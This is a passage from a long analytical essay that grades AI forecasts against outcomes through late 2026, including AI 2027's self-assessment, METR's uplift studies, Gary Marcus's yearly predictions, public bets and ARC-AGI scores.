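| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| AI R&D uplift | Rising through 2025 | About the level assumed for the start |
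| Compute | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. AI 2027 started from an inflated figure of 72%, as did some of the AI Digest volunteers. It predicted a gain of 13 points in a few months, but the best score was only 2.5 points above the starting figure. Because that figure was inflated, the real gain was larger than 2.5 points.

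The two grades for time horizons come from the same METR data. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model the forecasters had actually built. The second figure is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the right grade for the published forecast because readers in April 2025 saw the graph with the error. The forecasters say their newer model, had it been available then, would have given a result between the two.

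AI 2027 did best on OpenAI's revenue, which it underestimated by about 10%. Volunteers in the AI Digest survey, by contrast, predicted little more than half of the actual combined revenue of three companies.

The authors think that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stress that they are very unsure because companies keep these figures secret. If they are right, total computing power grew on schedule while the largest training run hardly grew at all. A compute-based forecast that tracks only the largest run would have missed most of what companies did with their new chips.

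### METR's developer trial

Uplift received by far the lowest grade. Second Thoughts puts it at 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point. Most of the shortfall comes from a mistake about early 2025 rather than slow progress afterwards.

AI 2027 had little evidence of AI's effect on programmers' productivity beyond their own reports. METR then ran a randomised controlled trial of early-2025 AI coding tools with open-source developers and found that tasks took longer when the developers were allowed to use the tools. The trial also made other evidence on uplift look weaker because, as a reader of the grading noted, it showed how unreliable people's own reports of their speed can be.

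After seeing the trial, the AI 2027 forecasters lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. They thought uplift had reached roughly their original estimate for early 2025 by the end of that year.

An invented example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.2 and reaches 1.4 after a year, but later evidence puts the true start at 1.05 and the true end at 1.2. Uplift has risen by 0.15, three-quarters of the predicted rise, but it has only just reached the scenario's starting level, so its pace along the original curve is about zero. One AI 2027 author told a reader that the grade was "arguably" too harsh for this reason. It is too harsh on the scenario's forecast of how fast uplift would grow in 2025, but fair on its estimate of how useful AI already was.

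The trial is weak evidence about later tools. In a more recent METR study, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and METR believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey, the median member of the technical staff reported coding twice as fast with AI. Even if that is accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

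### The claims without numbers

AI 2027's self-assessment judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to find users. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would work more like employees, which the self-assessment rates as fairly accurate. The clearest miss was the gap between companies. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the self-assessment puts the real lead among the top US companies at zero to two months.

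Some of these predictions are too vague to grade with confidence. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post thought the claim that companies would update their models "frequently" deserved a B at best, because he took it to mean retraining them on fresh data every day or week. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario puts that kind of continual learning in early 2027, so the claim about 2025 shouldn't be read that way.

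Another reader pointed to the graph of time horizons, where OpenBrain's model Agent-1 seemed to need a horizon of between a week and a month. No real system was close to that in 2025, yet AI 2027's self-grading marked most of the statements about Agent-1 as correct. This is a good objection, because a phrase such as "great at helping with AI research" can fit a much weaker system than the one intended.

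A third complaint was about the prediction on biological weapons. The authors counted it as on track because OpenAI had raised its risk rating to "high" and Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards. The reader noted that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing the safeguards, so both steps were partly precautions.

Other predictions were too easy. The scenario describes companies training models to follow a written specification, which its authors concede was already true when they published it. An outside review from the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events only about a month behind the scenario, but added that the predictions for mid-2025 were the easiest to verify. Those predictions were also only a few months old, so their success is weak evidence about 2027.

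Forecasters who grade themselves also choose which events count and how to average the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their estimates in a spreadsheet that others can check, and they based their headline figure on the less flattering averaging method. Both choices offer some protection against lenient grading, but they don't help with claims that can be read in two ways.

Second Thoughts raised a different problem with the 65%. Uplift was far behind, so the figure came mainly from things such as benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. The AI 2027 forecasters replied that revenue at the leading companies, which they consider a decent indicator of practical value, had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research,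 which the scenario's later dates depend on.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

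One reason was that time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as previously assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% to calculate dates. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 65%, because the list of predictions had changed. The project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had done well. It had also split uplift into separate estimates for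 public and internal models.

The same post has a simple method for dating the automated coder. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift in coding at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

This gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. An uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range, gives May 2029, and an uplift of 4, the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April, gives September 2027.

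The authors also made forecasts from revenue and from time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and each method feeds into the same model of effective compute. The authors say that they may have been biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before setting his numbers for it.

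### The predictions for 2026

The authors consider the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate, and its account of mid-2026 less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario. The scenario also gives OpenBrain security good enough to stop professional criminal groups, but the authors didn't think that Anthropic or OpenAI could protect themselves even against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen. They think that AI has plainly become a bigger topic and that they may have picked a poor measure. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven-month gap found by comparing benchmark scores.

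*AI 2027* forecasts that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Anthropic has already passed that figure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is $67 billion a year. The forecast valuation of $2.5 trillion looks harder to reach. A reader of the February grading cited a Reuters report that valued OpenAI at $840 billion that month, so its valuation would have had to triple in ten months.

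A central run of the authors' 2025 model gives a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success. METR's tasks are too short to test this. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which would leave them about seven months of growth short of 120 hours. He inferred this indirectly from Anthropic's benchmark scores, and the writer Ramez Naam reproduces the estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

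Naam argues that such figures have little to do with real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks for their staff. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for vague or impossible requests, and on tasks of nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the scenario overstates real task lengths more than a hundredfold, and that the gap is growing.

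Part of the gap comes from definitions. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of ten or more unexplained. As Naam acknowledges, AI 2027 forecast task lengths on METR's scale and warned that real work might be different. His figures therefore don't show that its forecast for METR's measure was wrong. They are better evidence against treating a long horizon on test tasks as a sign that AI can soon replace a company's engineers.

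### From the worst grade to five months ahead

Uplift had the lowest grade in February, but by November the authors thought it was ahead of the scenario. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

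Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the scenario. It is ahead even though the scenario has an uplift of 1.9 at the end of 2026, because the 1.9 applies only to software research and the 1.7 to all progress. If software and computing power each contributed half of all progress, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 times as fast.

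The result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. The agreement between the three methods in August had therefore done little to prevent error. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

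These revisions rely on evidence that outsiders can't fully check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was contributing.

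Naam offers two other explanations: Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration, as the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to be careful with such reports.

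The February and November results also measure different things. The February result estimated how much AI helped programmers and researchers, while the November result was inferred from the growth of one company's test scores. Some of the jump from far behind to five months ahead may reflect the new method, though METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the very low uplift assumed in February.

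Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. In late November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They discussed whether an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

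If 2027 ends without such AI, that will count against the authors' latest forecasts, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development. Since August the authors have stated that their dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but a long pause in development would make it impossible to tell whether they had been right.

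## The sceptics' predictions against the record

Where Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team went wrong about AI's abilities, they usually expected too much too soon. The people who doubted them have made predictions as well, from at least three different positions:

- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, expected gains to dry up as companies made language models larger.
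- Yann LeCun holds that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however well they score on tests.
- Ege Erdil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that scores are rising fast but expect the economy to change slowly.

Marcus publishes a list of predictions every year, so his record is the easiest to check. LeCun gave no date or test for his claim. A language model that could do everything a person can would refute it, but a higher score on any particular exam wouldn't. Jang (2024), who disagrees with LeCun, stated the opposing claim quite precisely: a standard language model, trained in the standard way and generating its output one token at a time, is enough for human-level intelligence. Jang thought many researchers, possibly most, believed this was false.

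Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has at least given a rough date. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts and outcomes, quotes Sutton's view that language models won't represent the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade", a prediction nobody can score before the 2030s.

### Marcus's yearly lists

In 2022 Marcus began writing that AI might be "hitting a wall". In June of that year Google's Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark far beyond what forecasters had expected. Marcus nevertheless counted his claim as confirmed in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, because many people in the industry had started to say in late 2024 that pure scaling was reaching its limits.

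His narrower claim, that larger models alone would bring smaller and smaller gains, has held up fairly well. GPT-4.5, a very large model, was disappointing. But reasoning models made big gains at about the same time, so anyone who took "wall" to mean that AI would stop improving was badly wrong.

The same problem affects Marcus's grades for 2024. He judged all seven of his main predictions for that year to be about right, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. He deserves credit for doubting that GPT-5 would arrive in 2024, since many people expected it. But o3 was a large exception, because it raised the FrontierMath record more than tenfold that December. Marcus focused on whether a product called GPT-5 would appear, and so gave too little weight to o3, the year's most important advance.

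He admits some other mistakes. He calls himself "flat out wrong about investors" because he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He also concedes that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared. But he warned in December 2022 that people would die in cases linked to chatbots, and reports of such a death followed in 2023.

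Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of those 17 as correct. They included no AGI, continued hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), unreliable agents, modest profits and the replacement of less than 10% of the workforce.

He didn't attach probabilities to his predictions. If "high confidence" meant 95%, he should have expected about 16 correct answers, and his Brier score would be 0.055, which is excellent. But in nine of the 17 predictions, he mainly forecast that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the US or the limited spread of driverless cars. Someone who predicted no change would have done almost as well on those.

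The prediction about agents was less obvious, because many companies were promising the opposite. Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the head of Salesforce had announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. He found that agents worked well for programming but that most other jobs had nothing comparable. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent tried for 14 minutes to choose a value from a drop-down menu and failed.

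Marcus reported no total for his eight less confident predictions, and their results look more mixed. He thought the valuations of AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply. He also expected the leading companies' models to converge, which was a better forecast than *AI 2027* made when it gave its fictional company a long lead.

Marcus's low-confidence prediction that no "GPT-5 level" model would appear is impossible to grade. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but he had defined "GPT-5 level" as an advance that the community would judge to be a huge leap, and he found the model underwhelming.

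For 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home robots would be mostly demonstrations, and that AI would be an issue in the US midterm elections. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. That caveat makes the prediction hard to refute, and OpenAI's even higher valuation in early 2026 doesn't refute it.

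He doubted that many people would still disagree in public about AGI by 2027. That fitted the mood at the end of 2025, when predictions of imminent AGI had gone out of fashion, as Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* describes. The mood had changed by November 2026, when the *AI 2027* team thought it roughly as likely as not that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

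### Bets and what the odds imply

A bet forces a sceptic to choose a date, and the odds limit what she can believe without expecting to lose money. If she risks $L$ dollars to win $W$, she gains on average only if the probability $p$ of the AI milestone satisfies

$$p < \frac{W}{W+L}$$

The last column but one gives this limit for five bets.

| Sceptic and date of bet | AI milestone | Sceptic gains if the chance is below | Status in December 2026 |
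|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | Two of seven milestones by January 2026 | 50% | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan, January 2023 | An A on five of six economics exams by January 2029 | About 50% | Open, but he expects to lose |
| Marcus, December 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| Litt, March 2025 | Mathematics papers as good as the best of 2025, by 2030 | 25% | Open, but he expects to lose |
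| Moll and Ho, August 2026 | US income per person up 15% in a year, by the end of 2033 | 20% | Open |

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against people who thought dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. The milestones in the bet included more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, more than 90% on MATH without a calculator, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could put away the dishes. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the deadline.

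Barnett later wrote that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor the predictions were. On MMLU, for example, the trend already pointed to more than 90% within a few years. His bet was about benchmark scores, though he had never thought that high scores would mean AGI was near, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He may still be right about that gap.

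Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed his mind almost as fast. He had given Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds that AI would not be able to write mathematics papers as good as the best few of 2025, without human help and at a similar cost. Less than a year later he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He was judging the kind of work he does himself.

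### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus's bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
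- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay that could win an Oscar
- make a Nobel-level scientific discovery
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. They can count a task even if nobody has built a system for it, provided one could be built with about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

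At these odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning. Marcus could think AI has an 85% chance of doing eight tasks and still want the bet, so, as he has pointed out, we can infer very little from his acceptance about what he expects. Brundage also can't win unless AI produces a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery, even if it does everything else on the list.

In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They weren't especially sceptical about the individual tasks, since forecasters on a related question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030.

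Taylor judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task but certainly not four of the ten. AI systems have since come closer on some of the others. Physical Superintelligence claims a computer-checked proof of an open conjecture, which uses some of the skills needed for the proof task. But the amended terms of the bet, which has another year to run, require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and one proof doesn't show that AI can do that.

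### Caplan's examinations

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm around the end of 2022, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest exams by January 2029.

Three months after the bet, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73, which was well above the 60 needed for an A and would have placed it fourth in the class. Caplan says in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, so the A came about six years earlier than he had forecast.

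Caplan first thought that GPT-4's training data had included the exam and its answers, which he had published on his blog. So he tried an exam from a completely new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that this time GPT-4 got the highest mark of all. Caplan hasn't conceded, because he sees a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan said that base rates had failed him, though he had arguably applied a good one to the wrong question. Most technologies do disappoint people who expect them to transform the economy, but that is little help in predicting a language model's marks in an economics exam. A reader of the original bet had warned that good marks might have little to do with useful work.

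### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of patterns, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first pattern in each pair into the second. On 28 October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was "not enough to beat ARC Prize", the contest they run. They wanted to combine it with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples.

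The ARC Prize results seemed to support the sceptics for a while. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that in 2024 the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, still far below the 85% target. The 2025 contest used harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the top score was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose models then caught up, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

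ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A model has to find out what the goal is as well as how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all of the games, and no model reached 1%. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that rapid gains on the test would be real progress towards AGI. They came within months:

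| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These percentages aren't shares of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the organisers compare the number of actions a model takes on each level with the second-best of ten people who are new to the game, and square the ratio:

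$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. One that completed every level with 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%. Astra may therefore have solved every level with slightly more actions than the person, or solved some levels perfectly and failed others.

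The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6's earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the record of play when it grew too long tripled the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

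Chollet argues that a truly general system shouldn't need help designed for the task. The Decoder reports a result that is a good reason for this rule. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. But OpenAI's two settings contain no hints about any particular game, and letting a model remember its earlier reasoning is more like letting a person use her memory than telling her the answer.

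Whether Knoop and Chollet were wrong in 2024 depends on what counts as deep learning. ARC Prize attributes the progress of 2025 to "refinement loops", in which a system writes a candidate solution, tests it and improves it. Knoop and Chollet could say that these loops were the missing ingredient they had called for. Jang could reply that a reasoning model still writes its output one piece at a time, as his claim requires. Jang's argument is stronger, at least for the general-purpose models. But the result concerns puzzles and games, while his claim was about human-level intelligence, and ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

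### Contaminated and narrow tests

When AI passes a test, sceptics often reply that the questions were in its training data. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* expected this to be a big problem with any bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. It is a serious worry for old tests whose answers are on the internet, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's mark on Caplan's new exam or the Olympiad gold that OpenAI's model won in July 2025 on that year's new problems.

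One of Taylor's predictions tested the contamination theory. In 2023 she wrote a puzzle about repeated words that models couldn't solve. She thought they might well solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail on a similar one. She has since marked this prediction as false and says she underestimated reasoning models in particular.

The objection that tests are narrow is harder to answer, because a new problem can still be of a familiar kind. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five Olympiad problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had done. The medal surprised many forecasters but wasn't much of an advance in ability.

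Lunt goes further in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He divides thinking into a shallow kind, which is recall and step-by-step logic, and a deep kind, which makes new and useful connections. He thinks language models have improved only at the shallow kind, which is enough for olympiad problems if you have already seen millions of similar ones. He attributes this to the models' design, because they pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word and keep little from one word to the next except the text itself.

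ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against Lunt, since its designers built the games to be unfamiliar, but he had predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would beat many games it had never played and still be unable to produce important scientific discoveries except by accident. It will be much stronger evidence against him if Litt loses his bet, because a paper as good as the year's best surely needs new connections.

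Lunt also expects no substantial speed-up of software projects by the end of 2027. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against this prediction, but it is based on test scores at one company, and the prediction has a year left to run.

Sceptics can reasonably say that no test score shows AI can do a job, but their position is weaker when they chose the test themselves. Knoop and Chollet had called ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards AGI, so they can't easily dismiss it as narrow. They have twice built a new version that people could pass and AI failed, and as long as they can keep doing this, it is fair evidence that AI lacks something. But models took over five years to master the first version and about six months to go from under 1% to 62.7% on the third.

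### What the enthusiasts got wrong

Taylor's collection also contains plenty of failures on the other side. These are claims about 2025 from 2024 and early 2025:

| Who | Claim | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Victor Taelin, programmer | His company will have AI that proves theorems as well as he does | False |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | False |
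| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| Miles Brundage | AI able to cause hundreds of deaths or billions in damage will probably arrive | Likely false |
| @kimmonismus | The agent Manus, with six more months' work, will replace half of white-collar jobs | False |
| @chatgpt21 | 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam | False (37.2%) |

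Some of these claims are worse than others. McLau gave a probability of 60%, and a miss at 60% gives a Brier score of 0.36, which a good forecaster will often get. Amodei seems to have been early more than wrong, because by 2026 some staff at leading companies were delegating all their coding to AI. The claim about Manus was absurd.

Elon Musk is the sceptics' favourite opponent. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet on his forecast of AGI. His claim about 2025 was false, and during that year he switched to forecasting superintelligence, which he said might arrive in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure". That deadline, the end of 2026, is a few weeks away.

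Predictions about hardware can also be wrong, though usually by less. Peter Wildeford thought it very likely that a 1-gigawatt data centre would be fully operating before mid-2026. In September the largest was still slightly below 1 gigawatt.

Taylor finds that most of the evaluated predictions about 2025 were too optimistic about AI, but warns that most people who make striking claims about the next year expect striking progress. Her sample therefore can't show that forecasters in general expected too much. The AI Digest volunteers, who answered questions they hadn't chosen, guessed too low on four of five benchmarks for the same year. Marcus compares his record with Musk's, which is easy to beat.

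### Slow economic effects

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Erdil is less sceptical than his reputation suggests. Taylor quotes him giving a 30% chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years, a figure he gets by extrapolating revenue growth. Barnett has predicted that US growth won't exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but he expects *AI 2027* to look roughly right until around then.

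Sceptics who doubted that AI would transform the economy have not been proved wrong so far. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $100 billion a year, which is extraordinary for companies of their age but only about a third of 1% of the US economy. This is weak evidence that these sceptics forecast better than others, because hardly anyone gave a high probability to a transformed economy by 2026.

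Later tests will be more informative. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033.

Some sceptics' bets have terms so generous to them that winning would be weak evidence for their view. *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces a wager by someone called Freddie, who wins if several measures of the US economy stay within set limits until February 2029. The limits allow the economy to grow by 35% in three years, or more than 10% a year, and unemployment to reach 18%. An economy near either limit would hardly be normal. He could still lose over a detail, because every official category of occupation must also keep more than half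 its jobs.

Expecting AI's effects to be slow is also different from expecting a crash. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a forum user, not Gary Marcus) both expect more gradual progress than *AI 2027* does, but Remmelt put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about a quarter, and Marcus put it at 4%. One criterion for a crash was annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, which made about 42 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Long before then, Remmelt had lowered his estimate to one in eight because, he wrote in the comments, he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving.

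### Scoring claims without dates

Many sceptical claims can only be proved right or only be proved wrong. Events could confirm that scaling will eventually run out, but they can't refute it, because there is always more time. Asked about a bubble that might burst in 2026, Chollet answered that what can't go on forever eventually stops, which is true in any year. Events could refute the claim that language models will never reach general intelligence, but never confirm it.

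Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and sceptic, has made more specific claims. On 1 January 2018 he put dates on his predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh annual review of them.

Even a dated prediction is hard to judge when people disagree about what counts as the event. Marcus predicted that people would weaken the definition of AGI, and Semafor notes that by the spring of 2026 the head of Nvidia was saying AGI had already arrived. Marcus's prediction of no AGI in 2026 will be right or wrong depending on which definition the reader uses. The tasks in his bet with Brundage are a much better test.

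"It won't happen this year" is also right every year until it is wrong, and counting correct years gives the sceptic too much credit. Take an invented example. A sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance each year and an enthusiast gives it 20%. After three years without AGI, the evidence favours the sceptic by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^3\approx 1.9$$

to 1, although she has been right three times out of three and many readers will think the enthusiast has been refuted. If AGI then arrives in the fourth year, the evidence from that year favours the enthusiast by 20 to 1, and the four years together favour him by more than 10 to 1.

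## The sources compared on the same kinds of milestone

Sceptics who gave no dates can't be compared on accuracy, and most other forecasters can be compared only in part because they made predictions about different things. In the table below, "low" means the result was higher than the forecast or came sooner, and "high" means the opposite. An empty cell means the source made no clear forecast, and "open" means the deadline hasn't passed. The first column combines the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 with the LEAP panel of 2025 and 2026.

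The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the tournament's probabilities. The volunteers' results come from Epoch AI. Most of the grades for *AI 2027* come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote it.

| Milestone | Tournament and panel | Metaculus and Manifold | Survey of researchers | AI Digest volunteers | Aschenbrenner | AI 2027 | Sceptics |
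|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Low: 8.6% (experts) and 2.3% (superforecasters) for Olympiad gold | High by 4 points (MATH, 2023) | Probably low by years (Putnam) | Low by 0.7 points (FrontierMath) | | | Low: Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their bet |
| Coding | Low: 14% against 33% (LEAP) | Low by 0.2 (RE-Bench) | Probably low | High by 7 points (SWE-bench Verified) | | High by 10.5 points (SWE-bench Verified) | |
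| Computer use | | | | Low by 13 points (OSWorld) | | About right, no number | About right, no number (Marcus) |
| Computing power | Probably low (cost of training) | Low by a factor of 19 (largest training run), high on chips | | | Within a factor of 1.4 (largest training run) | Mostly right, largest run probably high | |
| Revenue | | About right, then slightly low (OpenAI's first $10 billion) | | Low by a factor of 1.9 | High by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 (OpenAI trend) | Low by a factor of 1.1 | |
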